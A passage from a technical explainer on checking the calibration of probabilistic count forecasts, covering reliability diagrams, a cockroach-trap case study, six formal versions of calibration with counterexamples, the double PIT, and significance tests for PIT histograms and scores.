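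Assuming that the observed frequencies never fall as the forecast probability rises keeps the curve from jumping up and down by chance, but it can also make one kind of error look like another. For the forecaster who confuses quiet and busy days, the frequencies do fall, so the algorithm merges them all into a flat line at 0.70. The line is still far from the diagonal, but it makes the forecasts look uninformative rather than reversed.

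The curve would usually run from 0 to 1 even if the eight forecasts were calibrated. It starts at 0 whenever the event with the lowest forecast probability doesn't happen, which would be 95 percent of the time, and ends at 1 whenever the event with the highest forecast probability happens, which would be 90 percent of the time.

To judge whether the curve is too far from the diagonal, the analyst can add a consistency band. The analyst assumes the forecast probabilities are correct, simulates new outcomes from them and reapplies the PAV algorithm. After many repetitions, the middle 90 or 95 percent of the curves at each forecast probability form the band. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows how uncertain it is. Stan's plotting function draws confidence bands by default, so an analyst who wants to check a model should request consistency bands. Both kinds apply at one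 forecast probability at a time, so even a calibrated forecast's curve may leave the consistency band over a short stretch. The bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that the cases are independent, which daily sales may not be.

Estimating the curve without bins takes more data. If the forecasts take only a few different values, the curve's error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. If nearly every forecast is different, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many.

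### The cockroach traps

The data on cockroaches in urban apartments show how much a check of single events can add. They come from an experiment that tested whether a pest management programme reduced the number of roaches. For each of 262 apartments, the data give the number of roaches trapped, the number trapped before the programme, whether the apartment was treated, whether the building was only for elderly residents, and how long the traps were in place. The traps caught nothing in 36 percent of the apartments and more than 100 roaches in some others.

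Vehtari (2017) fitted several models to these data in the notebook *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, last revised in 2026. (The notebook mistakenly gives 64 percent, the share of apartments with at least one roach, as the share of zeros.) A Poisson regression clearly failed because the counts varied far more than it allowed. A negative binomial regression looked good, with no clear discrepancy in its rootogram and close to uniform PIT values for its leave-one-out forecasts.

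Vehtari then drew a reliability diagram for the event that the traps caught at least one roach, using the PAV algorithm and leave-one-out forecasts. The curve left the consistency band. According to Säilynoja and colleagues, who analysed the same data, the model was underconfident about apartments without roaches. About 90 percent of its probabilities of finding at least one roach lay between 0.5 and 0.9, and where the probability was near 0.5, the traps caught roaches less often than that. The model particularly overestimated the chance of roaches in apartments that previously had very few. The total number of zeros was within the range that the model predicted, so a bar chart of apartments with and without roaches did not show the miscalibration.

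Because of this miscalibration, Vehtari also fitted a zero-inflated negative binomial regression. Zero inflation means that there are more zeros than the assumed distribution allows. A zero-inflated model adds a probability π that the count is zero regardless of the rest of the model, so that

- Pr(Y = 0) = π + (1 − π) f(0),
- Pr(Y = k) = (1 − π) f(k) for k of 1 or more,

where f is the negative binomial PMF. Unlike in a hurdle model, a zero can come from either part. In Vehtari's model, both π and the negative binomial mean depend on the earlier roach count, the treatment, the type of building and the trapping time. The model can therefore make a zero very likely in one apartment and unlikely in the next.

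This corrected the predicted probabilities of a zero. The reliability curve stayed within the band, and the predicted probabilities spread over a much wider range, so they also better separated apartments with roaches from those without. The summed log leave-one-out probabilities of the observed counts rose by 22.9, with a standard error of 6.9, which is about 9 percent more probability on the observed count in a typical apartment. The rootogram and the PIT plot hardly changed.

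Vehtari also tried a Poisson model in which each apartment has its own mean, drawn from a lognormal instead of a gamma distribution. Like the zero-inflated model, it had a better-looking reliability diagram than the negative binomial model, although its overall predictive accuracy was about the same. The negative binomial model and its zero-inflated version gave similar estimates of how much the treatment reduced the number of roaches, and Vehtari thought that the choice between them would probably not affect a decision about the treatment. Zero inflation would be more useful for predicting which apartments would be free of roaches.

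A large number of zeros is not enough reason to add zero inflation. The online textbook Statistics4Ecologists explains that many zeros are normal when the mean is small, and that zero inflation is needed when there are many zeros despite a large mean. In the sales example, 80 percent of days have no sales, but the negative binomial distribution accounts for all of them. A zero-inflated Poisson forecast could match both the mean of 0.4 and the share of zeros, and would then pass a check of the event Y = 0. But in 1,000 days it would predict 78 days with one sale, 64 with two and 35 with three, when the expected numbers are 107, 43 and 21. On the square-root scale, all three gaps exceed Tukey's limits. The forecast would also predict eight or more sales about once in 14,000 days, but such days occur about once in 300.

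## Miscalibration that a flat histogram does not show

In the sales example, it hardly matters which version of calibration an analyst checks. The forecast never changes, so if its probabilities match the overall frequencies, or if its PIT values are exactly uniform, it must be the true distribution. Most real forecasts change from case to case, so the errors of one can cancel those of another. Forecasts that are all wrong can therefore produce both a flat PIT histogram and correct overall frequencies.

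### Six versions of calibration

The table gives six versions of calibration as Resin and colleagues define them, written for counts. u is the randomised PIT value and q_α is the forecast quantile at level α. "Given" means that the condition must hold within every group of cases that have the same value of the quantity after it.

| Version | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Pr(Y = k given f) = f(k) for every k | Among cases with the same forecast distribution, each count occurs as often as forecast. |
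| Conditional exceedance calibration | Pr(u ≤ α given q_α) = α for every α | Among cases with the same forecast quantile at level α, a share α of the PIT values is at or below α. |
| Threshold calibration | Pr(Y ≤ k given F(k)) = F(k) for every k | Among cases with the same forecast probability of k or fewer, k or fewer occurs that often. |
| Quantile calibration | Pr(Y < q_α given q_α) ≤ α ≤ Pr(Y ≤ q_α given q_α) for every α | Among cases with the same forecast quantile, at most a share α of outcomes is below it and at least a share α is at or below it. |
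| Probabilistic calibration | Pr(u ≤ α) = α for every α | The PIT values of all cases together are uniform. |
| Marginal calibration | Pr(Y = k) = average of f(k), for every k | Over all cases, each count occurs as often as the forecasts predict on average. |

Auto-calibration implies the other five forms of calibration. It is also the hardest to check, because the analyst needs many cases with exactly the same forecast, and a regression model may never produce the same forecast twice.

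Conditional exceedance calibration implies probabilistic calibration, and threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. Both implications follow from averaging. For example, if a share α of the PIT values is at or below α in every group, the same is true of all the groups together. The converses fail because errors in different groups can cancel out in the average.

Conditional exceedance calibration also implies quantile calibration. An outcome below q_α always has a PIT value of at most α, so at most a share α of outcomes can fall below the quantile. A PIT value below α occurs only when the outcome is at or below q_α, so at least a share α of outcomes must be at or below it. Resin and colleagues conjecture that conditional exceedance calibration implies threshold calibration too, but have no proof. No other implications hold among the six.

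Gneiting and Resin showed that the conditional exceedance, threshold and quantile versions of calibration are equivalent if all the forecast CDFs are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range. They are not equivalent for counts. Resin and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which the reliability diagram for "k or fewer" is perfect at every k, but a four-bar PIT histogram has heights of 1.00, 0.76, 1.24 and 1.00, and outcomes are at or below the forecast median only 46 percent of the time.

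### Why yes-or-no outcomes are simpler

If the only possible counts are 0 and 1, the probability of a zero, F(0), determines the whole forecast. Cases with the same F(0) then have the same forecast, so threshold calibration and auto-calibration are the same requirement.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that uniform PIT values are also enough to show that forecasts of a zero-or-one outcome are calibrated. Suppose that zeros occur with frequency g when their forecast probability is p. The PIT density for these cases is g/p below p and (1 − g)/(1 − p) above it, so it jumps at p if g differs from p. Forecasts with other values of p have their jumps elsewhere and cannot cancel this one. The overall density can therefore be flat only if g equals p for every forecast. A histogram with ten bars is a weaker check because jumps within the same bar can cancel.

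Marginal calibration remains weaker even for yes-or-no outcomes, because the forecaster who confuses quiet and busy days still satisfies it.

With three possible counts, the PIT density of each forecast can jump at two points, and two different forecasts can share one of them. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, half of the forecasts give 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent, while the true frequencies are 75, 25 and 0 percent. The other half give probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent, while the true frequencies are 25, 37.5 and 37.5 percent. The PIT density is 1.5 below one half and 0.5 above it for the first group, and 0.5 below and 1.5 above for the second, so the PIT histogram of all the forecasts together is flat.

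Comparing frequencies would still reveal this fault, because the forecasts predict a count of 2 in 12.5 percent of cases, but it occurs in 18.75 percent. Gneiting and Ranjan suspected that a flat histogram and correct frequencies together would not guarantee auto-calibration, and Gneiting and Resin later proved this with an example.

### Six wrong forecasts that pass

Resin and colleagues constructed a set of forecasts that passes every check in the table except auto-calibration. Suppose a product sells zero, one or two units a day, and a shop issues each of six forecasts equally often. Probabilities and frequencies below are percentages, and the PIT histogram has five bars.

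| Forecast | Forecast probability of 0, 1, 2 | True frequency of 0, 1, 2 | Heights of the PIT bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 30, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 40, 40, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 3 | 40, 20, 40 | 20, 20, 60 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5 |
| 4 | 20, 60, 20 | 10, 60, 30 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 |
| 5 | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 60, 20 | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 6 | 20, 20, 60 | 30, 10, 60 | 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |
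| All days | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Each bar's height is the true frequency of a count divided by its forecast probability. Under forecast 2, for example, the step for zero covers the first two bars, and zero occurs on 60 percent of days instead of the forecast 40 percent, so both bars have height 1.5. All six forecasts are wrong, but the last row shows that the overall frequencies are correct and the PIT histogram is flat. More bars would not reveal the errors, because no PIT density here changes within a bar.

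Reliability diagrams don't reveal the fault either, because each diagram shows only one event, and every event occurs as often as forecast. Forecasts 2 and 3 both give "no sales" a probability of 40 percent. It happens on 60 percent of days under forecast 2 and 20 percent under forecast 3, an average of 40 percent. Forecasts 4, 5 and 6 give it 20 percent, and the true frequencies of 10, 20 and 30 percent average 20. The same is true of "one or fewer", "exactly one" and every other event.

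Conditional exceedance calibration groups the cases by forecast quantile. At the 50 percent level, forecasts 2 to 5 form one group because they all have a median of 1. The shares of their PIT values at or below 0.5 are 65, 30, 40 and 65 percent, which average 50 percent. Forecasts 1 and 6 have medians of 0 and 2, and their shares are both 50 percent. At the other levels, each group's average share also equals the level.

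Checking the forecast mean does reveal the fault. Resin and colleagues call forecasts mean-calibrated if the average outcome equals the forecast mean among cases that share that mean. Forecasts 3 and 4 both have a mean of 1.0, but sales on those days average 1.3. Where the forecast mean is 0.8, sales average 0.6. Gneiting and Resin plot this comparison as a reliability diagram for the mean, using the PAV algorithm. An analyst who already knew to check the forecasts with a mean of 1.0 would need about 80 forecasts for the gap there to reach two standard deviations.

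Miscalibrated forecasts with a flat histogram are easy to construct. Resin and colleagues fix the forecasts and treat the true frequencies as unknowns, which turns each version of calibration into a set of linear equations. Six forecasts for three possible counts leave 12 unknowns, because the frequencies under each forecast must add up to one. A flat histogram and correct overall frequencies impose only six equations, so many sets of frequencies that differ from the forecasts satisfy all of them.

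Real forecast errors are unlikely to cancel exactly. The more realistic danger is that they partly cancel, which can make a large error look small.

The danger also depends on the model. If every forecast is a Poisson distribution, or a negative binomial distribution with the same size parameter, then the mean determines the entire forecast. F(k) falls as the mean rises, so two cases with the same F(k) must have the same forecast, and threshold calibration is equivalent to auto-calibration. This equivalence does not hold for the six forecasts above because they also differ in shape. For example, forecasts 3 and 4 have the same mean but variances of 0.8 and 0.4. Hurdle models, zero-inflated models and models with a varying size parameter can all produce forecasts that differ in shape.

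### The double probability integral transform

The randomised PIT makes F(Y) uniform by spreading each observation over its step. In *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, Yang (2024) instead leaves F(Y) as it is and works out what distribution it should have.

For a single forecast j, the chance that F(Y) is at most s is the height of the highest step in the CDF that does not exceed s. Call this height S_j(s), and let it be zero if even F_j(0) is above s. Averaging over all n forecasts gives

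H(s) = (1/n) × [S_1(s) + ... + S_n(s)],

which is the share of values of F(Y) that should be at or below s if every count follows its forecast. If F(Y) varies continuously, putting it through its own CDF makes it uniform. H(F(Y)) should therefore be uniform, and no random numbers are necessary. This is the double PIT.

To compute it for case i, the analyst

1. calculates a_i = F_i(y_i);
2. finds S_j(a_i) for every other case j;
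3. averages these n − 1 values.

The average for case i excludes that case because a_i is always the top of one of the case's steps, so including it would pull the result towards a_i.

Suppose a shop issues Poisson forecasts with means 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 on five days, and sells one unit on the day with mean 0.5. Then a_i = 0.910. The highest steps at or below 0.910 on the other four days are 0.905, 0.741, 0.809 and 0.879, and their average, 0.83, is the double PIT value. If the shop had sold nothing that day, a_i would be 0.607, the other days would contribute 0, 0, 0.449 and 0.301, and the double PIT value would be 0.19. The ordinary PIT would place that day without sales in the upper half of the forecast distribution, which the second transformation corrects.

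The method needs F(Y) to vary continuously, or nearly so. In regression models this usually requires at least one continuous predictor, such as price, or categorical predictors with many combinations. The running example doesn't meet this condition because every forecast is the same, so the second transformation changes nothing. For a day without sales, a_i = 0.670, each of the other days contributes 0.670, and the double PIT value is again 0.670. The analyst can still compare H with the observed distribution of F(Y), but for a fixed forecast this only repeats the comparison of predicted and observed frequencies.

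Yang tested the method on counts simulated from a negative binomial regression with size 2. Even with 50 observations, the double PIT values from the correct model, on a normal scale, stayed close to the diagonal of a Q–Q plot, while Pearson residuals clearly deviated from it. When Yang fitted a Poisson regression to 500 such counts, the double PIT plot was S-shaped. Points above the diagonal indicate that the forecast CDF is too high in that part of the distribution, and points below it indicate that the CDF is too low. Overdispersion makes the forecast CDF too low for small counts and too high for large ones, which produces the S.

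Yang applied the method to 900 counts of solder skips from an AT&T experiment on mounting components on circuit boards. All the predictors were categorical, but they had enough combinations for the method to work. A Poisson regression gave a pronounced S-shaped curve. A negative binomial regression removed most of the S shape but still fitted badly in the tails. Adding interactions between the predictors improved the fit considerably.

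### What the double PIT finds and misses

Resin and colleagues define double PIT calibration as exact agreement between H and the true distribution of F(Y). Auto-calibration implies double PIT calibration, which is equivalent to probabilistic calibration for continuous forecasts and to auto-calibration for yes-or-no outcomes. For counts, it neither implies nor follows from any of the other five versions in the table.

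The six forecasts above fail this check. F(Y) can take only five values there, so its distribution is easy to compare directly.

| F(Y) | Share implied by the forecasts | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| 0.6 | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

But the differences are so small that the largest, at 0.6, would reach two standard deviations only after about 580 forecasts. On days with forecast 2, "no sales" has a forecast probability of 40 percent but happens 60 percent of the time. An analyst who looked at those days separately would need about 24 of them, or about 140 forecasts in all, to find a difference of two standard deviations.

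Another example from Resin and colleagues, in which each of three forecasts occurs equally often, has the opposite problem. It passes the double PIT check but fails all the others.

| Forecast | Forecast probability of 0, 1, 2 | True frequency of 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 25, 25 | 0, 25, 75 |
| 2 | 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 |
| 3 | 25, 25, 50 | 25, 75, 0 |

Forecast 1 gives "no sales" a probability of one half, but a day without sales never occurs under that forecast. Forecast 3 gives two sales a probability of one half, and that never occurs either. The double PIT does not detect these errors because it uses only the value of F(Y), not the count that produced it. F(Y) is 0.5 both for a day without sales under forecast 1 and for a day with one sale under forecast 3. The forecasts give these two outcomes probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, while their true frequencies are 0 and 75 percent,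 so both pairs add up to 75 percent. The totals also match at the other values of F(Y).

Two simpler checks reveal the fault. The forecasts predict no sales on 33 percent of days, but only 17 percent of days have no sales. A PIT histogram with four bars has heights of 0.67, 1.33, 0.67 and 1.33. Resin and colleagues suggest using the double PIT together with the ordinary PIT for ordered outcomes, and these two examples support that advice because each check detects a fault that the other misses.

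Outcomes with a largest possible value, such as the number of successes in three trials, need an extra step, because F(Y) equals 1 whenever the maximum occurs. The analyst has to check first whether the maximum occurs as often as forecast, and then whether the remaining double PIT values are uniform. The second check alone can miss miscalibration. In one example from Resin and colleagues, the forecast probability of the lower of two outcomes is always half what it should be, yet the double PIT values for that outcome are perfectly uniform over their range.

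### Quasi-empirical residual distributions

Yang (2019), in *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions*, had already proposed another way to avoid random draws. For a correct count forecast, Pr(F(Y) ≤ s) = s holds only if s is the top of a step in F. The method therefore checks each level s mainly with cases where the top of a step is close to s.

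At s = 0.8, for example, a Poisson forecast with mean 0.2 is useful because F(0) = 0.819, and so is one with mean 0.8 because F(1) = 0.809. A forecast with mean 0.4 is not, since its nearest steps are 0.670 and 0.938. For each case, the analyst finds the step H_i(s) that is closest to s, leaving out steps at exactly 1, and gives the case a weight w_i(s) that shrinks as the distance grows. The quasi-empirical residual distribution function is the weighted share

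U(s) = sum of w_i(s) over cases with F_i(y_i) ≤ H_i(s), divided by the sum of all w_i(s).

If the model is correct, U(s) should be close to s. For yes-or-no outcomes, U is a smoothed reliability diagram, and for continuous outcomes it is the ordinary distribution of PIT values. For counts, it pools the reliability diagrams for "none", "one or fewer", "two or fewer" and so on into one curve.

Pooling has the same weakness as those diagrams. If the weights are narrow enough to use only exact matches, U lies on the diagonal for the six wrong forecasts above. U does detect the miscalibration in the three forecasts that the double PIT misses. At s = 0.75, it combines the event "one or fewer" under forecasts 1 and 2, where it happens 25 percent and 75 percent of the time respectively, and gets 50 percent.

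In simulations, Yang found that the curve stayed close to the diagonal when the model was correct, even for yes-or-no outcomes. It moved clearly away when the model lacked a predictor, ignored overdispersion or used the wrong link function, which connects the predictors to the mean. Yang considered the curve better than the usual residuals at distinguishing right models from wrong ones.

The method's result depends on how quickly the weights shrink, and Yang chooses the rate that brings U as close as possible to the diagonal, which makes a wrong model's misfit look smaller. Yang's later paper adds that the method needs a large sample and that its curve, unlike residuals, does not help identify the cause of a misfit. For most purposes the double PIT has replaced this method. The R package assessor, whose manual is titled *Assessment Tools for Regression Models with Discrete and Semicontinuous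 Outcomes*, implements both.

### Choosing a combination of checks

No practical check covers everything, so the choice should depend on what the forecasts are for.

| Use of the forecasts | Suitable checks |
|---|---|
| Issuing the same few forecasts many times | Frequency of each count within each forecast |
| Acting on one event, such as demand for more than two units | Reliability diagram for that event |
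| Stocking up to a forecast quantile | Shares of outcomes below it and at or below it, among cases with the same quantile |
| Adding up expected sales over many products | Reliability diagram for the mean |
| Publishing full distributions for many users | PIT histogram, overall frequencies, and reliability diagrams for the mean and a few thresholds |
| Improving a regression model | Q–Q plot of double PIT values, with the ordinary PIT histogram |

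The first of these methods tests auto-calibration directly, so an analyst who can use it should. Reliability for a single event is enough for a shop whose decision depends only on that event's probability. For example, a shop could use the six wrong forecasts to stock a second unit whenever the chance of selling two is at least 40 percent, because the forecast chance is correct on average at each value it takes. But the shop would plan its deliveries badly if it relied on the forecast means.

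### Checking within groups

Repeating any of these checks within groups of cases makes it stronger. If forecasts are auto-calibrated, their PIT values are uniform within every group that an analyst forms using only the forecasts. Splitting by forecast mean is a good start. In the example with six wrong forecasts, the overall histogram is flat, but for the days with a forecast mean of 1.0, the five bars rise in equal steps from 0.5 to 1.5. If a model's forecasts differ only in their mean, checking narrow groups of this kind comes close to testing auto-calibration itself.

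The groups must not depend on the outcomes. On days with four or more sales, all PIT values of the negative binomial forecast from the running example are above 0.97, even though the forecast is correct. An analyst who looked only at those days would wrongly conclude that the forecast was too low.

An auto-calibrated forecast can still be miscalibrated within groups defined by a predictor, such as the weekday. The shop with equal numbers of quiet and busy days has mean sales of 0.1 on quiet days and 0.7 on busy ones. A forecaster who doesn't distinguish between them issues the long-run distribution every day. This forecast is auto-calibrated, but its probability of no sales is too low on quiet days and too high on busy ones.

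Whether this counts as miscalibration depends partly on the definition. Resin and colleagues leave predictors out of their definitions, following Dawid's principle that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts and outcomes. Machine-learning researchers who study fairness, however, require calibration within many groups at once, which they call multicalibration. Either way, the shop's forecaster has ignored useful information, and forecasts that used it would be sharper.

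Yang's ordered curve checks the mean in this way without requiring the analyst to choose groups. The analyst sorts the cases by a variable z and, after each case, plots the share of total sales so far against the share of total forecast means so far. If the means are right, the curve follows the diagonal. It lies above the diagonal if the forecast means for the cases so far are too low, and below it if they are too high. For the forecaster who ignores the kind of day, if the quiet days are sorted first, the forecasts have reached 50 percent of their total halfway through the cases, but sales have reached only 12.5 percent of theirs.

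The size of the deviation can depend heavily on z, the sorting variable. Yang simulated 500 Poisson counts and left one of two predictors out of the model. Sorting by the omitted predictor produced a large deviation, while sorting by the fitted means or by an irrelevant variable produced only a slight one.

Yang found the same with real yes-or-no data on 3,154 middle-aged men, of whom 255 developed heart disease within eight and a half years. A logistic regression that left out age, an important predictor, looked adequate by most checks. Randomised residuals showed no problem, the double PIT deviated only slightly at the upper end, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed frequencies in groups, gave a p-value of 0.62. But the ordered curve sorted by age clearly showed that the model was missing something. Sorting or grouping by predictors the model omits is therefore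 worth doing, as well as by those it includes.

Every split also leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes the histograms noisier. With dozens of groups, a few will look miscalibrated by chance. A handful of groups, chosen before looking at the outcomes, usually works better.

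## Testing whether a deviation is larger than chance

Even a calibrated forecast produces a slightly uneven histogram, so an analyst needs to know how much unevenness to expect from chance. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least as large as the observed one if the forecasts are calibrated. Analysts usually reject calibration when the p-value is below 5 percent, so a sound test rejects 5 percent of calibrated forecasts. A test's power is the share of miscalibrated forecasts it rejects. With counts, several popular tests reject calibrated forecasts at rates far from 5 percent, mostly because they treat dependent quantities as independent.

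### Histogram bars are not independent counts

The chi-square test compares the number of observations O_j in each of J cells with the expected number E_j. Its statistic is

X² = (O_1 − E_1)²/E_1 + ... + (O_J − E_J)²/E_J,

and with ten cells it rejects when X² exceeds 16.9. It is tempting to apply this test to a non-randomised PIT histogram, with n/10 as the expected number in each of ten bars. Huth, in *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure*, a manual page for the R package coconots, describes a function that draws the non-randomised histogram and adds confidence bands from a standard chi-square test.

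The test assumes that each observation falls into exactly one bar, but the non-randomised histogram spreads an observation over several bars. In the sales example, the first six bars all depend on the share of days without sales, so they rise and fall together. Spreading also makes the bars vary less than independent counts would.

As a result, X² averages 1.4 for a correct forecast instead of 9. In a long record, it exceeds 16.9 less than once in 10,000 times instead of the intended once in 20. The test therefore almost never rejects a correct forecast, but it is slow to reject a wrong one. When sales follow the negative binomial distribution, X² takes an average of about 160 days to reach 16.9.

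Only the critical value needs correcting. The analyst can simulate outcomes from the forecasts many times, compute X² for each simulated histogram, and use the 95 percent quantile of the results. Here that quantile is about 4.4, and X² for the wrong forecast reaches it after about 32 days. The simulation also works when the forecast changes from day to day.

If the forecast never changes, the analyst can instead apply the chi-square test to the counts, with cells for zero, one, and two or more. The test statistic for the wrong forecast then reaches the critical value of 6.0 after about 30 days. But the forecast predicts fewer than two of those days in the last cell, too few for the chi-square approximation to be reliable. Resin (2023) proposed an algorithm that computes exact p-values in this situation.

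### Tests on randomised values

If each forecast is the correct distribution given everything that happened before, the randomised PIT values are independent and uniform. Any standard test of uniformity is then valid, including the chi-square test with ten bars, because each value falls into one bar. The disadvantage is that randomising adds noise. In the sales example, X² takes about 83 days to reach its critical value, compared with 32 for the non-randomised histogram with its simulated critical value.

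The p-value also depends on the random draws. Kheifets and Velasco (2018), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, tested models of monthly changes in the US Federal Reserve's interest rate, grouped into four ordered categories. For one model, a test based on a single set of draws gave a p-value of 0.516. Averaging the empirical CDFs from 25 sets before computing the statistic gave 0.078, and averaging them from 50 sets gave 0.026. A test without random draws gave 0.009.

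An analyst who uses randomised values should decide how many sets to draw before seeing any results. One set chosen in advance gives a valid test, though a weak one. With 100 sets, the analyst can report the median p-value and the range. Twice the median is a valid p-value, but the median alone is not. If the forecasts are calibrated, each p-value falls below α/2 with probability α/2, so on average a share α/2 of the 100 values does. Twice the median is below α only if at least half of the values are below α/2. A share that averages α/2 can reach one half with probability at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α, however strongly the p-values depend on one another.

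### A band around the whole curve

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test sets the same limit everywhere on the gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal, about 0.096 for 200 forecasts. However, the curve varies much less near its ends than in the middle. In the sales example, about ten of the 200 randomised PIT values lie above 0.99, where two are expected. A calibrated forecast would produce ten or more in only about one in 25,000 such records, but the gap at 0.99 is 0.04, well within the limit.

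Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, construct a band that is narrow where the curve varies little. If the PIT values are independent and uniform, the number at or below a point z follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability z. The analyst could draw a 95 percent binomial interval at each point, but a calibrated curve would have many chances to leave such a band. They therefore widen the intervals as follows:

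1. Choose a set of points z between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate many sets of n uniform values. For each set, find the point where the curve is most extreme, and record twice the binomial tail probability there.
3. Let γ be the 5 percent quantile of the recorded probabilities.
4. At each z, draw the binomial interval that leaves out a probability of γ/2 on each side.

About 95 percent of curves from calibrated forecasts then stay inside the band along their whole length. A faster method computes the probability of staying inside directly, which is possible because the curve's growth beyond a point depends only on its height there. For 250 values, this took 0.6 seconds on a 2015 laptop, compared with 10 seconds for the slower method.

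Using the band avoids having to choose the number of histogram bars. In one of their examples, a 20-bar histogram of 250 values stayed within its 95 percent intervals and a 50-bar histogram of the same values did not, while the curve stayed inside the band. They recommend plotting the curve minus the diagonal, because the band is otherwise narrow and hard to see in large samples. With 100 values, the band detected most departures from uniformity about as often as tests designed for them. It was less sensitive to values bunched towards the middle, which a forecast with too much spread produces.

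The word "discrete" in the title refers to PIT values computed from a limited number of simulated draws, not to discrete outcomes. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that the method doesn't work directly for count forecasts and leave an adapted version to future research. Randomised PIT values meet its assumptions, so an analyst can use the band with those. Around the non-randomised curve Ḡ(u), the band is too wide. For a correct forecast that never changes, the variance of Ḡ(u) is

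[u(1 − u) − (F(k) − u)(u − F(k − 1))/f(k)] / n,

where k is the count whose step contains u. The first term alone is the variance for randomised values. At the ends of a step the two are equal, but in the middle of the step for zero in the sales example, Ḡ(u) has only half the standard deviation that the band allows for.

### Tests based on exceedances and scores

In 2014, Wei and Held proposed two families of calibration tests designed for counts. One family is based on conditional exceedance probabilities. An analyst can test conditional exceedance calibration at level α, where q_i is the forecast quantile and u_i the randomised PIT value, with a logistic regression,

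log odds of (u_i > α) = a + b q_i,

in which calibration requires b = 0 and a = log((1 − α)/α).

The choice of level strongly affects whether the test detects a deviation. In the sales example, the quantile never changes, so the test concerns only a. At the 50 percent level, 40 percent of the PIT values exceed 0.5 instead of 50 percent, a difference that becomes significant after about 100 days. At the 90 percent level, 10.6 percent exceed 0.9 instead of 10 percent, a difference too small to detect in a record of ordinary length.

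The other family uses scores, which are penalties computed from a forecast and its outcome, such as −log f(y). If the outcome of case i follows its forecast, the score S_i has a mean E_i and a variance V_i that the analyst can calculate from the forecast alone. Meyer (2015), in *Calibration tests for count data based on proper scoring rules*, programmed two statistics for the R package surveillance:

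- Z = [sum of (S_i − E_i)] / √(sum of V_i),
- Z* = [sum of (S_i − E_i)/√V_i] / √n.

Both statistics approximately follow a standard normal distribution if the forecasts are calibrated, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. A large positive value means that the outcomes were more surprising than would be expected if the forecasts were calibrated.

The surveillance package's manual page, *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, lists the logarithmic score, the ranked probability score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. The test uses Z* by default, and the page mentions a recommendation to use it for low counts. The recommendation makes sense because the variance of the Dawid–Sebastiani score under a Poisson forecast with mean μ is 2 + 1/μ, which is 12 for a mean of 0.1 and about 2 for a mean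 of 100. Forecasts with tiny means therefore contribute most of the noise in Z, while Z* first puts all forecasts on the same scale.

A test file for the package, *Calibration tests for Poisson or NegBin predictions*, has an example with six forecasts whose means range from 0.1 to 100. The counts, drawn from negative binomial distributions with size 0.5, are 0, 0, 2, 14, 5 and 63. With Poisson forecasts, Z* is 6.1 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, 6.0 for the logarithmic score and 4.5 for the ranked probability score, while Z for the Dawid–Sebastiani score would be 4.3. With the correct distributions, all three Z* values are between −0.5 and 0.5.

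Six forecasts can be enough to detect a variance that is far too small, but may not be enough to detect a wrong mean. In an example on the manual page, the true means again range from 0.1 to 100, but every forecast has a mean of 1. The p-value is 0.70 with the Dawid–Sebastiani score and 0.13 with the ranked probability score. With a size parameter of 0.1, the forecast distributions are so wide that almost any count is compatible with them.

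In Wei and Held's simulations, all the tests controlled their error rates and had enough power to detect miscalibration. The tests were also powerful when Wei and Held applied them to forecasts of weekly meningococcal disease cases in Germany from 2001 to 2006.

In the sales example, with 50 days of data, the Dawid–Sebastiani test rejects the Poisson forecast about 5 percent of the time if the forecast is correct, and about 70 percent if sales follow the negative binomial distribution. Nearly all of these rejections come from surprisingly large counts. A day without sales lowers the sum by only 0.6, so 50 days without sales would give Z = −2.0, which is barely significant. With 48 or fewer days of data, the test cannot show that this forecast is too wide.

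Score tests can also miss errors that cancel in the average, as the PIT histogram can. Under the six wrong forecasts from the previous section, the average of each of the three scores equals the value the forecasts imply. In forecast 2, for example, zero and one both have a forecast probability of 40 percent. Zero occurs too often and one too rarely, but both have the same logarithmic score, so the average score does not change. A test based on Z has no systematic tendency to detect this fault, however long the record.

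The same idea extends to joint forecasts for several quantities, such as the sales of many products on the same day. The PIT is hard to use here because the outcomes have no single natural order. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) reduce each joint forecast and its outcome to a score, then test either the PIT value of that score or the difference between the expected and the actual score.

### When the parameters come from the same data

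The tests so far assume that the forecasts were fixed before the outcomes arrived. If an analyst estimates the forecasts' parameters from the same outcomes, the forecasts fit those outcomes better than the true distribution would, so the usual critical values are too high.

The share of days without sales shows how large this effect can be. Suppose sales over n days follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4. If the forecaster knows the mean, the gap between the observed share of zeros and e^(−0.4) has a standard deviation of 0.470/√n. If the forecaster uses an estimate λ̂ from the same n days, the gap between the observed share and e^(−λ̂) has a standard deviation of only 0.203/√n, because a record with many zeros also has a low average, which raises the predicted share along with the observed one.

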